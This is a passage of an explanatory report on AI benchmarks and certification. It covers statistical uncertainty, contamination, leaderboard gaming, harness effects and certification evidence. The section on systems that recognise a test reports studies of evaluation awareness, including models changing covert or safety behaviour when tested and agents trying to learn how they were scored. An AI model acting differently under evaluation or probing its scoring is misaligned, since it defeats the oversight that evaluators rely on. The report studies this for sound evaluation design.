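The hospitals publish 50 extra cases as examples and keep the 1,000 secret, so that developers cannot train their tools on the answers. People who run a test can also bias the result if they try out prompts on the same questions that they use for the final score, because they will tend to pick a prompt that happens to suit those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and most consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the reported result. The hospitals can use nearly all their cases for the result, because they plan to test each tool on its default settings and so have little to adjust.

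Whether to fix the prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. The network wants evaluators to grade every model's answers the same way, but accepts that models may need different prompts if the aim is to measure each one's best performance. A hospital wants to know how a tool will perform as delivered, so testing with the default settings makes sense. The hospitals should also record each tool's exact version, the date, the settings and the company that hosts the underlying language model, since the same model can perform differently with different hosts.

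One run per case may not be enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, urges NIST to treat repeated runs as essential. The researchers ran each of 14 models five times per task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. Their measure of reliability included whether a model behaves consistently and can predict its own failures.

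If a tool always misses the same 50 nurses, Larkfield could study those nurses to find the cause and correct the tool. A tool that misses a different 50 on each run has the same average score, but Larkfield would have no particular group to study.

### How much a score can prove

If a tool always returns the same ranking and misses 50 of the 1,000 nurses, its miss rate on the benchmark is exactly 5%. But the hospitals want to know how the tool will do on next year's nurses. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises its guidance on statistical models (AI 800-3), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. If the 1,000 nurses are a random sample, the tool's miss rate for similar nurses is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. So two products can differ clearly on the benchmark without good evidence that either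 would do better elsewhere.

A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the booking agent handles 3,000 conversations, drawn at random from real correspondence, and never cancels an interview by mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, provided the conversations are independent. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of:

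(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the hospitals can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any number of conversations without a failure, three divided by that number is a good approximation of this upper limit. An agent that handles 100,000 conversations a year could still wrongly cancel almost 100 interviews. If it had failed once in the 3,000 conversations, the upper limit would have been about 0.16%.

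This calculation does not work for cases that testers chose as likely to cause trouble. Suppose a security firm sends the agent 3,000 malicious emails and the agent resists them all. The firm did not draw the emails at random from those that real attackers will send, so the result puts no limit on how often attacks will succeed. The emails may not be independent either. If they are 50 variants each of 60 basic tricks, and the agent treats all the variants of a trick alike, the firm has in effect run only 60 tests, which would put the limit at about 5% even if the tricks were representative. Attackers also adapt. If one email in a million works, ordinary applicants will hardly ever write it, but an attacker who discovers it can send it every day. It is more useful to report which attacks the firm tried, how long it spent on them and whether any succeeded.

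Comparing two rounds takes more cases than people tend to expect. Suppose Larkfield's miss rate falls from 5% in March to 3% in September, with 1,000 different nurses in each round. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.05 × 0.95/1,000 + 0.03 × 0.97/1,000) ≈ 0.0088

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the two-point fall:

| Cases per round | Missed in March | Missed in September | 95% interval for the fall, in percentage points |
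|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 9 | −1.1 to 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 90 | 1.0 to 3.0 |

With 300 cases, the interval includes zero, so the tool may not have improved. With 1,000 cases, it probably has improved, but the gain could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

### Comparing one round with the next

The interval does not allow for the possibility that September's cases were easier. The hospitals have to replace some cases every time, because secrets leak and nursing jobs change. If they replaced all of them, they could not tell a better tool from an easier test. They therefore keep 300 of the original 1,000 cases and replace the other 700. Larkfield's results might then look like this:

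| | Missed in March | Missed in September |
|---|---|---|
| 300 shared cases | 18 (6.0%) | 18 (6.0%) |
| 700 other cases | 32 (4.6%) | 12 (1.7%) |
| All 1,000 cases | 50 (5.0%) | 30 (3.0%) |

The tool did no better in September than in March on the 300 nurses who appear in both rounds, so the whole improvement comes from the new cases, which are probably easier. But 300 shared cases are too few to be sure. If the tool recognised six of these nurses that it had missed in March, and missed six that it had recognised, the 95% interval for the change would extend about 2.3 points either side of zero, which does not rule out a real two-point improvement.

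Keeping all 1,000 cases would give a more precise comparison. If the tool corrected 25 of its earlier misses and made five new ones, the interval for the fall in its miss rate would be 0.9 to 3.1 points, compared with 0.3 to 3.7 for two separate samples. The organisers have to weigh this precision against the risk that developers learn the old cases.

A statistical model can use the shared cases to put every round on one scale. A simple version is:

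log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

In this equation, p is the chance that the tool shortlists the nurse, a is the tool's ability and d is the case's difficulty. The shared cases keep the same difficulty in both rounds, which lets the organisers estimate how hard the new cases are and adjust the scores. AI 800-3 uses a more elaborate model of this kind, which NIST applied to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The difficulty of the science questions for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. The hospitals therefore shouldn't rely on recruiters to choose new cases that are "about as hard" as the old ones.

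The organisers can also keep a copy of the March version of each tool and run it on the September cases. If the old version also misses only 1.7% of the new nurses, the new cases are easier. This is the most direct check, but it requires developers to hand over working copies or keep old versions running.

### When to test again

A fixed calendar lets buyers compare all 20 tools on the same date and prevents developers from choosing a test date that favors them. But a tool that changes monthly could change a lot in six months, so the hospitals could also run 300 cases after every update. A test of that size would reveal a jump in the miss rate from 3% to 10%, but would often miss a rise from 3% to 5%. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. The hospitals should therefore repeat an alarming test on fresh cases before they suspend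 a tool.

Some changes happen without an announced update. The network warns that a company hosting a language model may change its configuration and make the model worse, which an average score may not reveal. Running a few dozen cases every week would catch the worst of these changes cheaply. Even weekly tests may be too slow for security flaws. NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof that supports monitoring and updating AI systems continuously.

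An incident should also lead to a new test. If a nurse's complaint reveals the career-break fault, the hospitals can write 100 cases to find which other tools share it. They should report those results separately, because they chose the cases to expose a known fault. If they added such cases to the main score after every incident, the miss rate would appear to rise even if the tools stayed the same.

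### NIST's face recognition evaluations

NIST has run a recurring benchmark for face recognition for years. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, describes the tests as free, open to developers worldwide, and not a certification. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a developer may submit new software every four months. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) also limited its tables to two algorithms per developer. Both limits make it harder to submit dozens of slightly different versions until one happens to suit the hidden photographs.

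In the verification test, the software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can wrongly match two different people (a false match) or fail to match two pictures of the same person (a false non-match). A higher threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a developer could make either error rate very low by letting the other rise. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same false match rate and compares the false non-match rates. Biometric Update reported in 2020 that the best algorithms failed to match 0.25% to 0.35% of same-person pairs of visa or police photographs when the false match rate was set at one in a million.

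Face recognition algorithms have improved a great deal since NIST's earlier tests. Grother compares how old and new algorithms handle two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one scored the pair so low that 48% of pairs of different people would score at least as high. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched the pictures easily. One pair of pictures proves little, but running old and new algorithms on the same pictures is the right way to measure progress. Grother also charts "broad durable gains" for one American developer between 2017 and 2026.

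NIST (2021) reports that it corrected its hidden collection of police photographs for unsuitable images, such as tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the suspect. The correction lowered every algorithm's miss rate although no developer had changed anything, so anyone who compared the new table with an old one would have seen a false improvement. Because NIST holds the software, it can recalculate older results on the corrected images. The hospitals could not do this for a tool that runs only on Larkfield's servers.

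NIST also measures errors by group. For false matches, *FRTE Demographics* compares different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Software finds them harder to tell apart than, for example, a young Polish woman and an old Nigerian man. NIST reports the best and worst rates among the 50 groups formed by five regions, five age groups and two sexes.

False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. Grother gives results for one face recognition algorithm with its threshold set to allow about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. A border agency that looked only at the overall rate would badly underestimate how often the software wrongly matches young men born in Ghana.

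NIST separates differences in false match rates between groups from false non-matches, which depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. An airport can reduce false non-matches by improving the lighting or adjusting the camera for very tall and very short people. Better cameras will not fix the differences in false match rates, because these can occur even with good photographs, for example when the developer trained the software on too few faces from one region.

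These results apply only to conditions like those in the test. Grother expects a leading algorithm to find a person in a database if the photographs are recent, unaltered and reasonably clear, but lists twins and attempts to deceive the software among the exceptions. Very low-resolution images can also produce false matches. A police force that searches with blurred security footage should not assume that its error rate will match NIST's figures for police portraits.

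### AILuminate

AILuminate tests whether chatbots give harmful answers. The industry consortium MLCommons launched it in December 2024. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the working group included experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as academics and civil society representatives.

The benchmark covers twelve categories of hazard, which MLCommons sorts into three groups:

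- **Physical hazards:** violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction
- **Non-physical hazards:** non-violent crime, defamation, hate, breaches of privacy and breaches of intellectual property
- **Contextual hazards:** sexual content, and specialised advice on matters such as health or law.

The first version had more than 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on about half of them, and MLCommons keeps the rest secret for official tests. MLCommons adapted a set of AI models to judge whether each answer breaks the rules for its category.

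The grades run from Poor to Excellent, and most of them are relative. A chatbot is Good if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many harmful answers as a reference system built from openly available models, and Very Good if it gives fewer than half as many. Buyers can use these grades to compare a chatbot with the alternatives, but the grades are harder to compare over time. If MLCommons updates the reference system and the new one gives half as many harmful answers, a chatbot that has not changed could drop from Very Good to Good. The actual share of harmful answers is therefore more useful for tracking progress.

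Excellent, the top grade, has an absolute limit of fewer than 0.1% harmful answers, which is about 12 in a test of 12,000 prompts. At that level, the result depends as much on the accuracy of the grading as on the chatbot. If the automatic graders wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 200, a chatbot that gave no harmful answers would appear to have given 60. People would need to check the flagged answers before anyone could trust the top grade. The prompts were written to provoke harmful answers, so a rate of 0.1% on the test does not mean that one ordinary conversation in 1,000 goes wrong.

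The first version consisted of single questions in English. It left out hazards that emerge over a longer exchange or from many answers, including bias, so it would not have detected anything like the career-break fault. In February 2025, insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* reported that version 1.1 added French. MLCommons has since built a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes further work on images and on AI agents.

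Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good in normal use, but that every model tested did worse in the jailbreak tests. A buyer who sees an AILuminate grade should therefore check which benchmark it comes from. The new benchmarks make AILuminate more useful to buyers, but each one starts a new series of results. AILuminate will need several rounds of the same test before it can show a trend as clearly as NIST's face recognition results do.

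### Who should run it and who should pay

As a government agency, NIST can obtain visa and police photographs that no company could collect, and developers can take part in its programme for free. In July 2026 it began to apply the same approach more widely through its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which offers voluntary tests on hidden data, starting with image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

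However, a government programme depends on budgets and politics. NIST suspended its face and iris tests in 2025 to upgrade its systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. The tests have resumed, and NIST updated the verification results in January and March 2026. In 2020, when seven of the ten leading entries in the verification test were Chinese, Biometric Update noted that a bill in Congress would have excluded Chinese and Russian companies. This would have made the ranking much less informative, even for American buyers.

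The NIST centre that drafted AI 800-2 has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties include helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards, so foreign developers could reasonably wonder whether it would treat them fairly.

A consortium such as MLCommons can draw on engineers who understand the products, and its members can agree to use the results. But some of those members sell the chatbots that AILuminate grades, so they have an interest in where the boundary between Good and Fair lies, even if nobody tampers with the scores. A consortium should at least let people outside the industry set the grade boundaries and hold the secret prompts.

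Some benchmarks combine public and private work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which the company Scale published in October to help government agencies assess the risks of AI models in chemistry. The agencies get a specialised test without building it. Scale also supplies training data to AI developers, so it would be better if somebody else ran the test and published the results.

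An independent institute would have the least stake in the scores, but it would have to find money and data every year. Fees from the developers would recreate the problem of auditors who depend on the companies they assess. Fees from the hospitals would avoid that, and if each of Larkfield's 200 customers paid €2,000 a year, the institute would have €400,000. But once it published the results, hospitals that had paid nothing could also read them, and many would probably stop paying. This is a good argument for public money, preferably a grant for five years or more, because a benchmark that ends after two rounds shows little about progress.

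An institute with such a grant would probably be the best choice to run a benchmark of CV-screening tools. The hospitals would supply the applications under strict data-protection rules, and recruiters, nurses' unions and developers could comment on the scoring rules. Only the institute would see the secret cases, and it would publish every tool's results on a date it had announced in advance.

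## How benchmark scores go wrong and how to detect it

Even an independent institute with secret cases can publish a misleading score. If Larkfield's miss rate falls from 5% to 3%, the tool may have improved, or Larkfield may have trained it on the test cases, submitted only the version that happened to score best, or changed the settings. The test might also measure something other than skill at picking nurses, or the tool might behave differently when it recognises a test.

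### Tasks seen in training, and tests that reject correct answers

A language model learns from enormous amounts of public text. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, the model can pass partly from memory, a problem called contamination. Keeping test questions secret reduces the risk, but many popular benchmarks are public.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task describes a real bug that programmers have since fixed. The model writes its own fix, and automated tests that it cannot see check whether the fix works. OpenAI created this version of SWE-bench in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

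The company first became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting. Contamination is the most likely explanation when a correct answer contains information that nobody gave the model.

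To check whether models had already seen the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the answers, so another model checked that it had not given them away. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original correction or exact details of the description, and Gemini did so given only a task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. A model may also benefit from text it cannot recite, so a failure to reproduce anything would have been weak evidence that the scores were unaffected.

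Faulty scoring can make scores too low. A warning sign is a group of tasks that capable models keep failing. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often the tests accepted only one particular solution, for example by requiring a function name that the task description never mentioned.

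That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If the other tasks are sound, a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for honest improvement, and a score of 95% would have been suspicious.

The audit covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it could not show how often the tests accept a wrong solution. That problem also affected SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, some because incomplete fixes could pass, and withdrew the recommendation. The pass rate of leading models on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the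 broken ones. Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as broken. The engineers rejected 249 of the 731 tasks, while a review led by AI agents rejected 200.

### The best of many attempts

Luck affects every score, and a company that can try repeatedly can stop after a lucky one. Suppose Larkfield submits 20 versions of its tool, all with a true miss rate of 5%, and chance alone decides which of the 1,000 nurses each version misses. The standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and the lowest of the 20 measured miss rates will on average be about 1.9 standard errors below the true rate. Larkfield can therefore expect to publish a miss rate of about 3.7% without improving the tool.

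*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how developers could privately test several versions of a chatbot on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers, and publish only the best score. Only a handful of developers knew about this option. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Between two otherwise tied chatbots, that gap would imply that users prefer the higher-ranked one about 57% of the time.

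LMArena, which runs the site, disputed some of the paper's claims, replying that any developer may submit more models and that a developer who tests fewer is not being treated unfairly. This answers the complaint about access, provided everyone knows the rules, but not the statistical objection, because if every developer tried 20 versions, all the scores would be too high. LMArena would have a better defence where the versions differ in quality, since picking the best is then ordinary product development.

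A second test on fresh cases can distinguish between these explanations. Larkfield's miss rate will probably go back to about 5% if its chosen version was merely lucky, but most of the gain will remain if that version is better. The second test must be final, or Larkfield could retake it and choose its best result. The organisers should also keep a public count of each company's submissions, including the ones it withdrew. But they can count only the submissions they know about, and Larkfield could enter extra versions through a subsidiary.

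### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it reached that score only with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

The difference comes from the "harness", the software around the model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an earlier case in which the standard harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages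 instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

A score that swings when somebody changes an apparently minor setting probably depends heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for that model, released in September, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
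| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The reasoning effort setting changed the score by 45 points with the standard harness but hardly affected it with the adapted one. With the standard harness, the model also scored lower with a little reasoning than with none.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, argues that testing every model with the same set-up, without any company's special settings, keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. OpenAI replies that its own settings are the ones customers get. A shared set-up is the right choice for comparing models under identical conditions, but a company's own settings are better for predicting how its product will perform.

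ARC Prize now reports labelled scores for both the standard and adapted harnesses, which is the obvious check, but readers still have to notice the labels. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on the standard harness and, in the same column, 99.95% for GPT-6, released two months later, on the adapted harness. GPT-6 scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a remarkable improvement, but about 37 points of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

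Testing more set-ups is expensive, since each run of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Two labelled scores also won't help a buyer who uses a third set-up. For example, Larkfield's tool might read whole CVs in the institute's test but only the first two pages in the hospital group's cheaper subscription.

### Tests that miss their target

A benchmark can have clean cases, honest entrants and sensible settings and still measure the wrong thing. Its construct validity is the degree to which it measures the quality it is said to measure. For Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They found weaknesses in almost all of them:

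- About 22% did not define what they were measuring. Where there was a definition, it was contested in almost half the cases, as with "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.
- Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. But the failings are so common that a certifier shouldn't assume a benchmark is valid just because it appeared at a good conference.

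A benchmark may be measuring the wrong thing if it ranks models in much the same order as tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two tests of bias should rank models similarly, and neither should closely resemble a test of reasoning. They found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, had more in common with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A model that reasons well may work out the right answers to BBQ's questions even if it is biased. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model, so a company could improve a model's reasoning and appear to have made it fairer.

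The rankings alone cannot show which benchmarks are valid. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, which could mean that some are bad or that the concept has several legitimate meanings. There is also no proven test of bias to compare the others with. Benchmarks can even agree because they share a fault, such as relying on the judgements of equally prejudiced recruiters.

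Suppose the hospitals worry that their benchmark rewards good writing rather than good nursing. They could rewrite 200 CVs in more polished English without changing any facts, then ask one group of recruiters to judge the originals and another to judge the new versions. If the first group considers 40 of the nurses worth interviewing and the second group considers 60 worth interviewing, the benchmark is partly a writing test. This experiment would catch only this fault, and the hospitals would have to suspect any other fault before they could test for it.

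### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that software in certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesel cars turned the emissions controls on fully only during official tests. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

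Official tests and routine checks on cars already in use had revealed nothing. Researchers at West Virginia University made the discovery after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, hired them to test three diesel cars. The council hoped to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre. It was not looking for fraud. In spring 2013 the researchers tested the cars in a laboratory and on the road, driving each more than 1,500 miles in California. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times.

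The road tests exposed a gap but not its cause. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but its engineers did not admit to the software until September 2015, more than two years after the tests.

A language model can learn during training what tests look like, without anyone writing such software for it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.50, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal signals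 of six models instead of asking them, and found that the signals distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six.

It is less clear how often models act on the knowledge that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite several sources, including Anthropic's 2026 system card (published report) for Claude Opus 4.7, in which changing a model's internal signals of awareness also changed its safety-related behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises studies with differing results. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, the effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models were small at most. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under evaluation had tried to learn how they were being scored.

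An outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to a 2026 Anthropic document cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Declining seems better than publishing a reassuring score with a caveat in a footnote.

Mentioning the test in its reasoning is an obvious sign that a model has recognised it, but not mentioning it is weak evidence that the model hasn't. Li and colleagues note that models mention tests less than 1% of the time when they answer without visible reasoning, but these models may still recognise them. They recommend measuring how recognisable a benchmark is and reporting the result beside the safety score. Their method asks models directly whether they are being tested, which probably overstates what a model would notice unprompted. The method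 could also understate this if a model lies, and nobody has yet tested whether models answer the question honestly.

The closest equivalent of a road test is a disguised trial. Larkfield's tool could easily recognise the career-break test, because the laboratory adds CVs one at a time to the same pool of 9,999 others, which no employer would do. The hospital group could instead mix the test CVs into real applications, with the originals in spring and the altered copies in autumn, and remove them before anyone arranges interviews. Suppose 200 originals reach the top 2,000 in both tests, but the number of copies that do so falls from 196 in the official test to 140 in the disguised trial. The tool would pass the official test but fail the disguised trial. Before accusing Larkfield, the group would have to rule out other causes, such as stronger competition in autumn. It could do so by sending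 half the originals and half the copies in each season, never both versions of one CV in the same season.

### What a certifier should demand

A certifier that relies on a benchmark score should get the following from the company or the benchmark's organisers:

- A definition of the quality the benchmark measures, with evidence that the score reflects it. Bean and colleagues provide a checklist that the organisers could fill in, with a reason for every item they skip.
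- A signed statement of how many versions the company tested and what each one scored.
- The exact version, harness and settings behind the score, and confirmation that customers get the same ones.
- A review of a random sample of passes as well as failures, by people who know the job.
- The margin of error, and a result on cases written after the company finished training the system.
- A measurement of how easily the system recognises the test, and the result of a disguised trial if the score concerns safety.

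A small company might be unable to afford the whole list. If the certifier can require only one check, it should run fresh cases itself through an ordinary customer account. This makes contamination, lucky submissions and special settings much less likely to affect the result, and gives the system fewer signs that it is being tested. If Larkfield advertises a miss rate of 3.7% and the certifier measures 5.2%, the certificate should give the 5.2% figure with its margin of error. Fresh cases will not help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing, so the certifier still has to read the definition before paying for the test.

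## Measuring whether certification reduces harm

Certified AI systems could cause fewer incidents than uncertified ones even if the certificate did nothing, because careful companies are more likely to apply for one. Suppose 1,000 companies sell AI systems. Half of them are careful, and 2% of these have a serious incident each year. The other half are careless, and 10% of these have one. If 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones get a certificate that changes nothing about how they work, the results look like this:

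| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 400, of which 8 have an incident | 100, of which 2 have an incident |
| Careless companies | 100, of which 10 have an incident | 400, of which 40 have an incident |
| All companies | 500, of which 18 (3.6%) have an incident | 500, of which 42 (8.4%) have an incident |

The certified companies have 57% fewer incidents. A buyer could sensibly use this certificate to pick a safer supplier. But if a government made certification compulsory because of these figures, 6% of all companies would still have an incident each year.

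Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the certificate halves every holder's risk, but 80% of the careless companies get it and only 20% of the careful ones do, perhaps because careless companies have more need to reassure customers. The certified companies then have an incident rate of 4.2%, against 3.6% for the rest, so an effective certificate looks slightly harmful.

### Study designs that allow for selection

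The cleanest way to avoid selection bias is a lottery. If 600 companies apply for a certificate and the assessors can handle only 300 this year, drawing lots makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody can measure. Researchers then have to compare all the winners with all the losers, including winners that failed the audit or dropped out. The dropouts are probably careless, so leaving them out would bias the comparison in favor of certification.

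A government that wants everyone certified eventually can introduce the requirement in one region at a time, for example every six months, and compare the regions that have it with those still waiting. The order should be random. If the regions with the most complaints last year go first, they may well improve even without certification, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

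Researchers can also use a pass mark. If companies need 80% to pass, those that scored 79% and those that scored 80% differ mainly by luck, so a later difference in their incident rates is probably due to the certificate. But a company that just failed has usually done the same preparation as one that just passed, so this comparison misses any benefit of preparing. The comparison is also unreliable if auditors raise borderline scores to the pass mark, as they did in Gujarat before the reforms. Ten companies at 79% and 60 at 80% would suggest that auditors had done this.

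When none of this is possible, researchers can compare how certified and uncertified companies change over time. If the incident rate falls from 6% to 4% among companies that get certified and from 9% to 8% among the others, the estimated effect of certification is a reduction of one percentage point. This method removes any constant difference between the groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without certification. A company that hires a good safety manager might both improve and apply for a certificate, and researchers would wrongly attribute the manager's work to the certificate.

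All these designs need a lot of companies when incidents are rare. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 7%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of companies they need in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The number rises quickly as the difference gets smaller:

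| Incident rate without the certificate | Incident rate with it | Companies per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 7% | 1,350 |
| 10% | 8.5% | 5,850 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 14,700 |

If only half of the lottery winners go through with certification, the third row also applies to a certificate that lowers the rate to 7%. A small study that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that a certificate is useless.

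### Workplace inspections

Some of the best evidence on outside checks comes from a lottery that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to decide which dangerous workplaces to inspect. These workplaces had injury rates two to four times the national average. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces entered in the lottery between 2001 and 2010.

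Random selection for an OSHA inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over four years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it selected, so an inspection reduced these injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). At $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent about $4,250 for each injury prevented, which seems cheap even if the true effect is somewhat smaller.

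Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. The true effect may well be larger, because OSHA also inspected 24% of the comparison workplaces within three years. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

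An earlier California study, *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012), compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.5% and their cost by 26%. Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had analysed the inspections "the way scientists analyze a clinical trial". This slightly overstates the similarity. California had picked the firms at random, but the researchers did not know which others had been in the draw and had to find a matching group themselves. A US Department of Labor review with the same title rated the evidence as moderate for this reason.

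Neither the California study nor the national one found that inspections damaged sales, employment or firms' chances of survival. This is encouraging for anyone who wants authorities to inspect AI companies, but less relevant to certification, because OSHA's inspectors have the state's authority and take no fee from the workplaces they visit. Injured workers also know they have been injured, whereas most of the nurses whom Larkfield's tool wrongly rejects don't know that the rejection was wrong.

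### Management-system certificates

ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems, is probably the closest well-studied analogue to ISO/IEC 42001. It has existed since 1996, long enough for researchers to see whether certified factories pollute less.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether certification reduces harm. *Greener standards, cleaner production* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies that used measurements of pollution or energy use instead of managers' opinions. Eight found an improvement, six found no significant difference and one had mixed results. The last, Jeong and Lee's 2022 study of 2,690 South Korean plants, found that certification made energy use less efficient.

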